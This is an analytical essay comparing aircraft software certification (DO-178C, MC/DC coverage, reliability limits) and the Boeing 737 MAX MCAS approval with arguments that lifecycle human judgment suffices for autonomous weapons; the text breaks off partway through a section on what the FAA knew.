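# Certification in aviation and medical devices as a model for human judgment exercised before military AI is used

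## What it means to judge a machine before it is used

When an officer approves an air strike, or an aviation authority approves the flight software of a new airliner, a person judges what a machine may do. The officer judges a single act against one target shortly before it happens, while the authority judges a design, perhaps years ahead, for every act that will follow from it. The software will act thousands of times, in weather and traffic that nobody at the authority will see, and no official will approve each movement of the rudder.

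Autonomous weapons have turned this difference into a dispute between governments. Once switched on, such a weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action, so an officer may have no chance to approve a particular strike. Some governments and scholars reply with the lifecycle claim, which holds that people exercise enough judgment over a weapon or other military AI system during its design, testing, doctrine (the standing instructions on how forces fight) and deployment that they need not exercise it again at each use. The engineer Mary Cummings has even proposed certifying autonomous weapons instead of controlling each use. Civil regulators have judged aircraft and medical devices before use for decades, and their practice offers a comparison for the lifecycle claim.

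### The vocabulary of certification

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets stated requirements for stated uses. Strictly, the term belongs to aviation, and regulators "approve" or "clear" medical devices, but "certification" can cover both where the difference does not matter. For example, before the public may ride in a passenger lift, an inspector examines it against a written standard and signs a certificate. People then use the lift for years without an inspector present.

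Two kinds of checking, verification and validation, come before the signature. Verification means showing that a product meets its written requirements. For example, if the specification gives a stopping distance for a lift's brake, a test run with a loaded lift shows that it stops within that distance. Validation means showing that the requirements are the right ones for the intended use. A lift can pass every test in its specification and still be wrong for a hospital, because whoever wrote the specification had an office block in mind and the doors are too narrow for beds. More testing against the same specification would not reveal this problem.

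The operating envelope is the set of conditions within which the maker has shown that the product works and the authority permits its use. A lift's maximum load is part of its envelope. An overloaded lift may arrive safely, but nobody has judged that it will. Weapons can have envelopes too. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists the limits that people can set on an autonomous weapon: which type of target it may attack, for how long, over what area, and in what surroundings, for instance only where there are no civilians. That last condition is harder to maintain than a load limit, because civilians can enter an area after it has been checked.

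An approved product rarely stays the same for long. Change control is the set of rules for which changes need new evidence or approval, and who must give that approval. A caretaker may replace a bulb in a lift without asking anyone, but if the lift gets a new brake or control program, an inspector must check it again.

Incident feedback is the duty to report failures in service and the power to order a correction or stop use. If lift doors close on a passenger's arm, the owner has to report it, and the authority can order every lift of that model shut down until the maker finds the fault. Aviation is the usual model. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, investigators of an airliner crash ask whether the user or the technology failed, then trace through the logs who was responsible for the poor training or the faulty component. The essay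 recommends the same practice for autonomous weapons. Passengers on the next flight, though, depend more on somebody's power to ground the fleet than on tracing responsibility.

Independent review is judgment by someone who did not build the product and can refuse to approve it. A lift inspector, for example, does not work for the lift company, and the lift stays out of service if she refuses. A colleague who checks the designer's drawings may catch just as many errors, but the company can overrule him.

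### How governments state the lifecycle claim

Since 2014 diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Its parties decide by consensus, so any of the 128 countries that have ratified it can block a text, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The main agreed text so far is a list of eleven guiding principles. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, says the parties agreed on ten in 2018, added the eleventh in 2019 and endorsed the whole list that November.

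Three of the principles annexed to the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2019) refer to a weapon's life cycle. Under principle (b), humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and states should consider this "across the entire life cycle of the weapons system". Under principle (c), the one added in 2019, human-machine interaction may be "implemented at various stages of the life cycle of a weapon" and should ensure that any use complies with international law. Principle (g) makes risk assessment part of design, development, testing and deployment.

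These sentences do not fully support the lifecycle claim, because they place human involvement at many stages without establishing that the early stages are sufficient. The parties also affirmed the list "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". The vagueness was partly deliberate. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that campaigns against these weapons and reports on the talks, recounts that the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom objected to every reference to human control and did not want the phrase in the new principle. The group is not neutral, but its account fits the adopted wording of principle (c), which mentions interaction but not control.

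The *Report of the 2019 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), on lethal autonomous weapons systems, records the disagreement in an addendum containing the chair's summary of the meetings. Delegations agreed that people can exercise responsibility for the use of force at various stages of a weapon's life. The chair also recorded the view that human judgment must be "reasonably temporally proximate to an attack, to remain valid", which would rule out relying on a three-year-old test report. Several delegations thought that human control depended on being able to intervene after activation. Others answered that many weapons already in service cannot be supervised in real time, and that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can call it back. That answer has some force, since an artillery crew cannot recall a shell, but the crew did choose where to aim it a few seconds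 or minutes earlier.

The United States has worked out the most detailed version of the position. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US paper for the Geneva talks, explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and functions of a single weapon. Less human involvement may be more appropriate for the Phalanx, a gun system that shoots down incoming missiles, because it is faster and more accurate than any gunner.

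The same paper separates judgment from control. An operator might control every part of a weapon yet exercise hardly any judgment, by "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve whatever the system recommends. Conversely, a machine that takes control away from a person can still do what the person wants. The paper's example is a US Air Force system that takes the controls when it detects that an aircraft is about to fly into the ground, then returns them to the pilot. The example illustrates the distinction well but applies less well to weapons. No pilot ever wants to hit the ground, so engineers can decide once what the system should do, whereas what a commander wants to hit changes with the day and the place.

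American officials' 2018 paper leaves to the commander the judgments that the law of war requires, including distinction (attacking only military targets) and proportionality (not causing civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain). For weapons that pick their own targets, *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) proposes that a commander may lawfully switch one on without having a specific target in mind. The commander could, for example, confine the weapon to an area that is itself a military objective, or aim it at a class of object, such as incoming projectiles, if the weapon identifies them reliably enough. Before switching it on, the commander has to weigh the expected harm to civilians, using information on how many are likely to be in the area and how well the weapon's autonomous functions perform.

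A commander in the field cannot measure that performance. Testers measured it earlier, under conditions they chose. So on the American account, the commander's judgment depends on the testers' earlier judgment. If the tests were poor or covered a different kind of terrain, even a conscientious commander's weighing will be poor.

Australia took a similar position in 2019, when its delegation presented a "system of control" with controls embedded at every stage of "design, development, training and usage", as quoted in Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*. The delegation argued that such a system would ensure accountability and responsibility.

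### Where writers on the subject place the judgment

Scholars have been more specific than diplomats about who does the judging. *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, an essay on the law and security policy website Just Security, divides the work among developers, commanders and operators. Developers choose the learning method, collect and clean the training data, and design the operator's screen. Each choice has legal consequences, since a system trained on unrepresentative data may systematically misidentify targets, and no later order corrects that. Commanders decide whether to deploy the weapon, and can confine it to a mapped area, to certain categories of military objective or to a number of hours. Operators guide the weapon, watch it and stop it. On this account, they have in some ways the least control of the three, although the public imagines them as the safeguard.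 They tire, they trust the machine too readily, and it may act faster than they can follow.

The Hoover essay likewise argues that humans have the most control during political decisions, initial ideas and early research, and that the system is most autonomous when it is used.

Both essays are probably right about influence. An engineer who selects training images may do more to determine what a weapon will hit than the soldier who launches it. But influencing what a weapon hits is different from judging an attack, and the engineer may never have pictured a village with a school in it. The Just Security essay comes close to conceding this by warning against assuming that human control exists "when, in practice, it may not". It says governments "must specify where, when, and by whom judgment is exercised".

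The other side asks for meaningful human control, a disputed phrase that its supporters often take to mean real human control over each attack. The reason, according to Boulanin and colleagues, is that the surroundings trigger an autonomous weapon, so the person who activates it does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. They hold that humans must keep their role in decisions to use force "in specific attacks", and that the user needs "reasonable certainty about the effects". Yet much of what they recommend happens before the weapon acts, such as limiting its targets and its hours or keeping civilians out of the area. They also recommend supervision and the power to intervene "where necessary". The two camps are therefore closer than their slogans suggest. Both accept that design and testing matter, but they disagree over whether somebody must also have considered the specific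 attack and its location.

ABC News reported that the Geneva talks ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to make the rules binding. *'Killer robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

### Five questions for any early judgment

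Anyone who says that people have already judged a machine should be able to answer five questions:

- Who judged it?
- On what evidence?
- For which conditions?
- What reopens the judgment?
- Who can withdraw it?

An inspector from outside the company judged the lift fit to carry a stated load in a stated building, based on a loaded test run and an examination against the standard. The lift must be judged again if it gets a new brake or someone reports an injury, and the authority can close it. If any of these elements is missing, the certificate gives less assurance than it appears to. For example, if it didn't state the load and the building, a sound test of an office lift could be taken as permission to install it in a hospital.

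The United States offered partial answers in its 2020 commentaries. It said that legal advisers should take part throughout development, and that the people who review a weapon's legality should know its likely effects from realistic testing. They should review the weapon again if it is modified, or if there is a plan to use it in a way that differs significantly from the uses they first considered. This is in effect change control, and reviewing new uses of unchanged equipment is a sensible rule for any product.

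The proposals are less detailed on failures in service. Armed forces should have procedures for reporting "incidents involving potential violations" of the law. But under the same commentaries, unintended harm to civilians from an equipment malfunction is not a violation "as such". A force that reported only suspected violations could therefore leave out a weapon that misread its sensors and killed the wrong people, the sort of event an aviation authority would most want to hear about. The American list of accountability practices also includes investigations and "disciplinary and punitive measures", but these all apply to people, and the list includes no power to withdraw the weapon's approval. The list was a proposal for an international text, so American domestic practice may be stricter.

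## Flight software under DO-178C

Many airliners can land without a pilot touching the controls. In thick fog, an automatic landing system follows radio beams from the ground, raises the nose just before touchdown and keeps the aircraft on the centreline as it slows. The pilots watch their instruments and can disconnect the system, but at fifty feet they have only a few seconds to notice a problem, so the passengers depend mostly on the people who judged the software years before the flight.

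Those people follow DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. RTCA, an American standards body for aviation, published the first DO-178 in 1982 and the current version in December 2011, jointly with its European counterpart EUROCAE. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the standard's reasoning for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US authority that certifies aircraft. They report that the 1992 version was a complete rewrite and that the committee behind the 2011 version was told to stay compatible with it. Most of the method is therefore more than thirty years old.

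### From hazard to design assurance level

Before anyone writes software, engineers list the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong. According to LDRA, a company that sells tools for testing flight software, a separate standard, ARP4754B, requires this hazard analysis before system development starts. The effects of a failure in automatic landing vary widely. If the system switches off at 1,000 feet and sounds a warning, the pilots climb away and try again. If it fails to raise the nose and gives no warning, the aircraft may hit the runway hard enough to break up.

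Regulators sort such outcomes into five categories of failure condition. A catastrophic one could involve multiple deaths and the loss of the aircraft, according to SAE International's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*. An undetected failure to flare falls into this category. A hazardous one may kill or badly injure a few people, or leave the crew barely able to cope. A major one adds a lot to the crew's workload, a minor one adds a little, and one in the last category has no effect on safety.

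US rules for airliners require that a catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure cause one. The FAA interprets "extremely improbable" as about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators based this number on a rough calculation from historical accident rates. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the risk equally among them. The figure therefore reflects a policy on how much risk aircraft systems may add, rather than measurements of a particular machine.

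The worst effect of a failure also determines the design assurance level, a grade from A to E that sets how much evidence the software needs. DO-178C expresses that evidence as objectives, which are results the maker must show. The table follows a summary by Rapita Systems, another maker of testing tools, but the last column adds a second, commonly quoted count.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target rate per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
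|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 71 | 30 or 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 18 or 21 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 5 or 8 |
| D | Minor | may exceed 1 in 100,000 | 26 | 2 or 5 |
| E | None | none | 0 | 0 |

The target rates apply to failure conditions of the aircraft, and nobody assigns a rate to the software. Engineers add up failure rates for the altimeters, processors and motors in a landing system because these parts wear out at rates that manufacturers can measure. Software does not wear out, and two copies of a program with the same fault will both fail on the same input. Engineers therefore leave software out of the sum and rely on the evidence for its level.

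The largest step in the table is from D to C. At level D the maker has to show that the main requirements are sound and that the finished program meets them, but may leave the layers in between largely unchecked. From level C the maker must also check the detailed requirements, the design and the source code. Holloway and Graydon show that the remaining steps are small. Level B adds seven objectives: three on compatibility with the computer that will run the software, three on whether people can verify the requirements and design, and one on test coverage. Level A adds a stricter coverage measure and a check on any machine code that has no counterpart in the source code.

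Levels A and B differ more in who does the checking. When an objective requires independence, someone other than the person who produced an item must check it. The two published counts give different totals, but in both, level B has thirteen more such objectives than level C, and level A has twelve more than level B. Holloway and Graydon also list thirteen for the step from C to B. This independence is weaker than independent review, because the checker may be a colleague at the next desk with the same deadline.

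### Plans, requirements and reviews

The maker first writes five plans, which cover certification, development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. The Plan for Software Aspects of Certification describes the software, its level and how the maker intends to meet the objectives. The maker seeks the authority's agreement to this plan early, because a dispute about methods is much easier to resolve before coding starts than three years into it.

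DO-178C prescribes few methods. Holloway wrote in a 2015 paper, reprinted in Holloway and Graydon, that this may surprise people who know the standard only from its academic critics. A maker must satisfy the standard's objectives but can propose its own activities for doing so, subject to the authority's approval.

The main technical work is writing a chain of requirements, each more detailed than the last. For automatic landing, the aircraft's designers might require a touchdown at no more than three feet per second. The software team turns this into high-level requirements, such as beginning the flare at fifty feet as measured by radio altimeters. Low-level requirements then specify how often to read the altimeters and how to compute the nose angle, and programmers write code from them.

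The team records the links between these layers in both directions. By following them downwards, a reviewer can find a requirement that nobody implemented. By following them upwards, she can find code that nobody asked for. (A neural network, whose behaviour comes from training, has no lines of code that a reviewer could link in this way.)

Sometimes the software team adds a derived requirement, meaning one that does not follow from any higher-level requirement. Suppose the landing system has three altimeters, and a designer decides that the software should ignore any reading that disagrees with the other two. This is sensible when one altimeter fails, but if two fail in the same way, the software discards the only correct height. The team must send derived requirements back to the people who did the hazard analysis.

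DO-178C needs this loop because it does not address safety directly. Holloway and Graydon found that the standard depends on the assumption that the requirements contain everything needed for safety once the safety engineers have seen the additions. If that is true, a program that meets its requirements is also safe enough. DO-178C covers verification thoroughly but leaves most of the validation to others. If everyone overlooks the case of two faulty altimeters, the maker can satisfy all 71 objectives and still deliver a correct implementation of a bad requirement.

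People then review each layer against the one above it. They check, for example, that the high-level requirements are accurate, consistent and testable, and that the algorithms behave properly where a value jumps suddenly. Testers write tests from the requirements, not the code. Some tests use normal inputs, while others check robustness with abnormal ones, such as an altimeter reading that freezes or arrives late. Some tests have to run on the type of computer that will be used in flight.

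Throughout, the maker keeps configuration records. It labels every document and program version, writes a report on every known problem, and archives old versions together with the tools that produced them. Holloway and Graydon explain that without problem reports, someone may find a fault and then forget it, and that without control over loading, nobody knows which version is in which aircraft. The compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) also belongs in the archive, since another version of it might produce slightly different machine code from the same source.

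### How much of the code the tests reach

Tests may cover every requirement and still leave parts of the program that never run. Developers therefore measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercise. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) sets out what each level requires. At level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. At level B, they must also make every decision (a point where the program chooses between courses of action) come out both true and false. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, in which the tests show that each condition within a decision can change that decision's outcome on its own.

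Suppose the landing system must warn the crew in two situations. One is when the aircraft is below 200 feet (A) and has drifted too far from the radio beam (B). The other is when the two channels of the autopilot disagree (C). The programmer writes the decision as (A and B) or C. With three conditions that are each true (T) or false (F) there are eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

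| Test | A: below 200 feet | B: off the beam | C: channels disagree | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | yes |
| FTF | false | true | false | no |
| TFF | true | false | false | no |
| TFT | true | false | true | yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, and the warning changes between them, so A affects the warning on its own. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFF and TFT show it for C.

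MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests for n conditions, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With three conditions, a tester could easily run all eight combinations. NASA's software handbook treats MC/DC as the option for cases where running every combination is impractical. Hayhurst and colleagues report a survey of level A software from five aircraft units, with nearly 20,000 logical expressions. About four fifths had a single condition, but two expressions had 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 independent inputs would take nearly 22 years at a hundred tests per second, while MC/DC might need only 37 tests.

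Using fewer tests can miss errors, as the landing example also shows. If the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes A and (B or C), all four tests still give the expected answers and achieve full MC/DC. Yet the faulty program gives no warning if the channels disagree at 1,000 feet, because A is then false. A tester working from the requirements would probably catch this, since disagreement alone is required to trigger the warning and an obvious test is to try it at several heights. Testers therefore have to derive the tests from the requirements and use coverage only to check them.

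If the measurement reveals code that no test has reached, the maker must find out why. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there. Hayhurst and colleagues warn against writing a test from the unreached code, because the tester will tend to assume that whatever the code does is correct. All this is expensive. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, describes a survey in which many developers considered MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant.

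### What the authority checks, and on what legal basis

The FAA usually reviews a project in four stages. Its reviewers look first at the plans, then at the requirements, design and code once a good part of them exists, then at the tests and coverage results, and finally at the finished record. They work by sampling, so a reviewer might pick the fifty-foot flare requirement, trace it to the code and test results, and ask for the problem reports along the way. At the end, the maker submits a Software Accomplishment Summary, which compares the finished software with the agreed plan and lists the remaining known faults.

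The authority can choose how closely to review a project. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an advisory circular better known as AC 20-115D, allows for projects in which the FAA takes no part in this liaison. The maker then meets the liaison objectives by producing the required documents, although the FAA can still ask for any of the evidence. The maker's own staff may therefore have done more of the judging than the certificate suggests, a concern that became prominent after the 737 MAX crashes.

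DO-178C is not itself law. The regulations require safe systems, and AC 20-115D describes DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance for software. A maker may propose another way, but one who chooses the circular's way must follow it in all applicable respects and satisfy every objective for the software's level. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same position in its *AMC 20-115D* (2017). It adds that an alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety and that EASA must approve it for the particular product.

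This arrangement allows new methods without letting makers lower the standard. Few makers depart from DO-178C, because they would have to prove that their alternative is equivalent.

### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Butler and Finelli (1993) explained in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* why testers cannot measure the reliability of the most critical programs, such as the landing software, by running them for a long time and counting the failures. Software with a fault always gives the same wrong answer to the same input in the same state, but its inputs arrive unpredictably, so its failures look random from outside. If they occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of running for T hours without one is e^(−λT).

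Suppose testers run a program for T hours and see no failures. To be 95% confident that its failure rate is no worse than λ per hour, T must be long enough that a program with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of running without failure. This means e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT ≈ 3. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, T is about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years.

More computers shorten the wait, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli took a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, and calculated the average wait for one failure. Testing one copy of the system would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies would take 114 years. Testing faster than real time helps only when inputs are rare. A program that received one input a day and could process each in a tenth of a second would take about 16 months to test,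 but flight control software typically receives at least ten inputs a second.

Engineers have proposed two ways around the problem. In the first, they track how the failure rate falls as they remove faults, then extend the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, 98% of inputs caused a failure after the first fault was removed, and under 0.1% did after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 faults were removed, but the last would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

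The second proposal is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli recount, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

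Even a better experiment could not show that versions of critical software fail independently. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they should fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, testers could run them for a hundred years and probably see no simultaneous failure. The testers would then judge the system to be about a thousand times more reliable than it was.

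A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, whereas testing covers only a sample. RTCA published a supplement, DO-333, for makers who use such methods. But a proof that code meets its requirements doesn't reveal errors in the requirements themselves, such as the one in the case of the two faulty altimeters.

### Does DO-178C certify the product or the process?

If a failure rate is too low to measure, a level A approval does not show that the software achieves it. Critics conclude that DO-178C certifies how a company developed its software, not how reliable the software is. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification.

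Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C and its companion document often don't explain why each group of objectives is sufficient. The committee members who tried to write such a rationale agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but not on why. The objectives are probably best understood as the accumulated judgment of experienced engineers, which is valuable, but nobody calculated that meeting the 71 objectives produces a one-in-a-billion failure rate.

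Ashmore (2014), from Britain's defence research laboratory, argues more narrowly in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Because of the exceptions, standards are unlikely to require quantification, so a maker who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. This seems right, and it is compatible with Butler and Finelli, whose objection concerns only extremely low failure rates.

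Defenders of DO-178C point to its service record. Holloway wrote in a 2015 paper that no fatal commercial aircraft accident had been attributed to a software failure, and that software-dependent warning systems had nearly eliminated a once common type of accident, in which a crew flies a sound aircraft into the ground. This is real evidence, but it predates the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. The phrase "software failure" also excludes accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were flawed.

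A service record cannot demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion per hour either. A fleet of 5,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates 150 million hours in ten years. If a program never fails in that time, the same formula supports a failure rate of about one in 50 million per hour, which is still twenty times too high. This also assumes that nobody changes the program and that it is in use throughout every flight, whereas an automatic landing system is used for a few minutes on a minority of flights.

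The other defence is redundancy. The target of a billionth applies to the whole landing system, which has several channels, monitors that compare their outputs, and pilots who can take over. The argument is strong for hardware, because separate power supplies and casings give good reason to expect independent failures. Identical copies of a program provide no such protection, and separately written versions provide an unknown amount. A simple monitor that works on a different principle from the main program is probably better, though nobody can measure how much better at such low failure rates.

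The critics are therefore right about the number, but approval has value because the record is still good reason for passengers to trust software built this way. Part of that record, however, comes from what aviation authorities and operators do after approval.

### Limits, changes and failures in service

An approval comes with limits. The FAA approves a flight manual for each type of airliner, and US rules forbid flying the aircraft outside the manual's operating limits. For automatic landing, these might include a maximum crosswind of 20 knots, certain flap settings, and runways whose radio beams meet a given standard. These are good limits because the crew can check them. For example, the control tower reports the wind a minute or two before touchdown, and if it is too strong, the pilots land by hand or go elsewhere.

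Changes to the software require the judgment to be reconsidered. Under AC 20-115D, the maker of a modified program carries out a change impact analysis to determine what the change affects and which checks to repeat. For example, a new filter for altimeter readings takes a few lines of code, but it slightly delays the height signal, so the maker may have to repeat tests of the landing flare even though the flare code has not changed. The maker then reports the results to the authority in the certification plan or the accomplishment summary.

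Moving an unchanged program to another aircraft can also require new work. According to the FAA, the maker must review the program's history in earlier installations and plan how to resolve any safety problems found there. The maker must also compare the program's existing level with the level the new aircraft requires. For example, software developed to "Level 2" under the 1985 version of the standard is acceptable for levels B, C and D but not for A. The 2020 American proposals for weapons contain a similar rule.

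Separate rules cover changes to the aircraft as a whole. US regulations define a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Every other change is major and needs FAA approval. Makers can approve minor changes by a method the FAA has accepted beforehand, so the rules depend heavily on honest classification, and "appreciable" is open to interpretation.

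Under the changed product rule, a maker who changes an approved aircraft must in principle meet the safety rules in force when it applies for approval of the change, not those of the original approval. The rule has exceptions, including for changes that are not significant, parts that the change does not affect, and cases where compliance would be impractical or add little to safety. Each exception is reasonable, since makers would have little reason to improve an old aircraft if every improvement meant redesigning the rest. But together they allow a design to stay in production for decades while parts of it meet only older rules, as happened with the 737 MAX, which derives from an aircraft the FAA first approved in 1967.

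The holder of a design approval is legally required to tell the FAA about listed kinds of failure in service, such as a fault that interferes with control of the aircraft, normally within 24 hours of establishing that one has occurred. Airlines must file their own reports of failures and defects. These duties apply even when no one has broken a rule, so they cover plain malfunctions, which the American proposals for weapons could leave out.

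The FAA can act on these reports by issuing an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order about a type of aircraft, engine or part. It does so when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. A directive may require an inspection or a software update by a certain date, restrict how crews use the aircraft, or ground it. Anyone who operates an aircraft in breach of a directive commits a separate violation with each flight.

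Automatic landing is an example. In December 2021, American phone companies were about to switch on 5G transmitters at frequencies near those of radio altimeters. The aircraft had not changed and their software still met its requirements, but the altimeters might now give a wrong height close to the ground. The FAA issued a directive prohibiting automatic landings, among other operations, wherever it had warned of interference. It acted before any accident and let the aircraft keep flying in conditions where the original evidence still held.

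## The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA restricted automatic landings before 5G had caused an accident, but it waited longer to act on the Boeing 737 MAX. It certified the aircraft, a new version of the 737, in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. FAA staff then estimated that the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its life without a fix, but the aircraft kept flying. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157.

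Two inquiries examined how the aircraft was approved. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reviewed the certification records and reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the committee's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), from an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The House report's judgments about motive deserve more caution than the documents it reproduces.

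### What MCAS did

The MAX's engines are larger than those of the previous 737 and are mounted in a different position, and the plane's nose tended to pitch up in some manoeuvres. Boeing corrected this with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When pilots flew by hand with the wing flaps up, MCAS could turn the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

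MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The MAX has two sensors that measure it, one small vane on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them. If the vane in use stuck at a high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down in level flight. When the pilots used their trim switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS reset and could push it down again.

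This happened to the Lion Air aircraft on two consecutive flights. A mechanic had just fitted a refurbished vane that gave false readings. On the first flight, an off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat recognised the problem and told the crew to use the cut-out switches, which cut electric power to the stabilizer. They landed safely, but the captain left this out of the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about the remedy. On their flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the crash. On the Ethiopian flight it activated four times.

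### How its authority grew

Boeing had used an earlier MCAS on a military tanker, the KC-46. According to the House committee, that version took readings from at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the control column. The MAX version had none of these protections.

MCAS was originally designed to act only at high speed, when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Then test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees. An aircraft can approach a low-speed stall without any unusual g-force, so g-force could no longer serve as a second condition. As a result, one faulty angle-of-attack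 vane could activate MCAS minutes after take-off.

The stabilizer moved at 0.27 degrees per second, so a movement of 0.6 degrees would take just over two seconds, and one of 2.5 degrees about nine.

A change this large should have reopened the safety assessment. JATR found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any version after the one that worked only at high speed. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need to revise the assessment when it added low speeds. This reasoning has some basis, since a given stabilizer movement has more effect at high speed, but the new version could move the stabilizer four times as far.

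### The hazard rating and the four-second pilot

Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS as hazardous, one category below catastrophic. The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe therefore did not require Boeing to use both angle-of-attack vanes.

The probability of a hazardous failure must be below about one in ten million. Boeing met this limit partly by assuming that the aircraft had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in the part of its flight envelope where the failure was hazardous. Under that assumption, the system itself needed a failure probability of only one in 10,000. JATR objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and that using it this way was not standard practice.

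The rating also depended on Boeing's assumption that a crew would recognise the fault in one second and respond in three more. In four seconds the stabilizer would move about one degree, which a pilot could easily correct. JATR traced the three-second figure to guidance from the 1960s, when crews watched their autopilots constantly, and found no study to support it. A NASA study of airline pilots had measured much longer times, even for events the pilots expected.

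Boeing had contrary evidence from November 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing increased MCAS's authority more than three years later. The House committee found that Boeing repeatedly cited the test result in internal documents but never gave it to the FAA, because no rule required it to.

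Boeing also assumed that the crew would fully restore the trim after each MCAS activation, so many activations would be no worse than one. In June 2016, however, a test pilot found MCAS countering his attempts to trim the aircraft. An engineer asked whether this was a safety issue, and a colleague thought it was not, apart from the possibility that a pilot might eventually end up in "a large mistrim". In both crashes, MCAS repeatedly countered the pilots' attempts to trim the aircraft and left it in a large mistrim.

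Boeing also assumed that the crew could concentrate on the stabilizer. But a faulty vane also triggers a stall warning that shakes the control column, and it produces false airspeed and altitude readings. Boeing had analysed how vane failures would affect the whole aircraft, but only for the worst combination, in which one vane stops working and the other gives wrong readings. That combination already counted as catastrophic, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. It never examined what a single faulty vane would do with MCAS installed, although this failure was much more likely.

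### What the FAA knew and who approved the work

In 2013 Boeing employees feared that presenting MCAS as new could mean "greater certification and training impact", according to minutes that the House committee obtained. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed.

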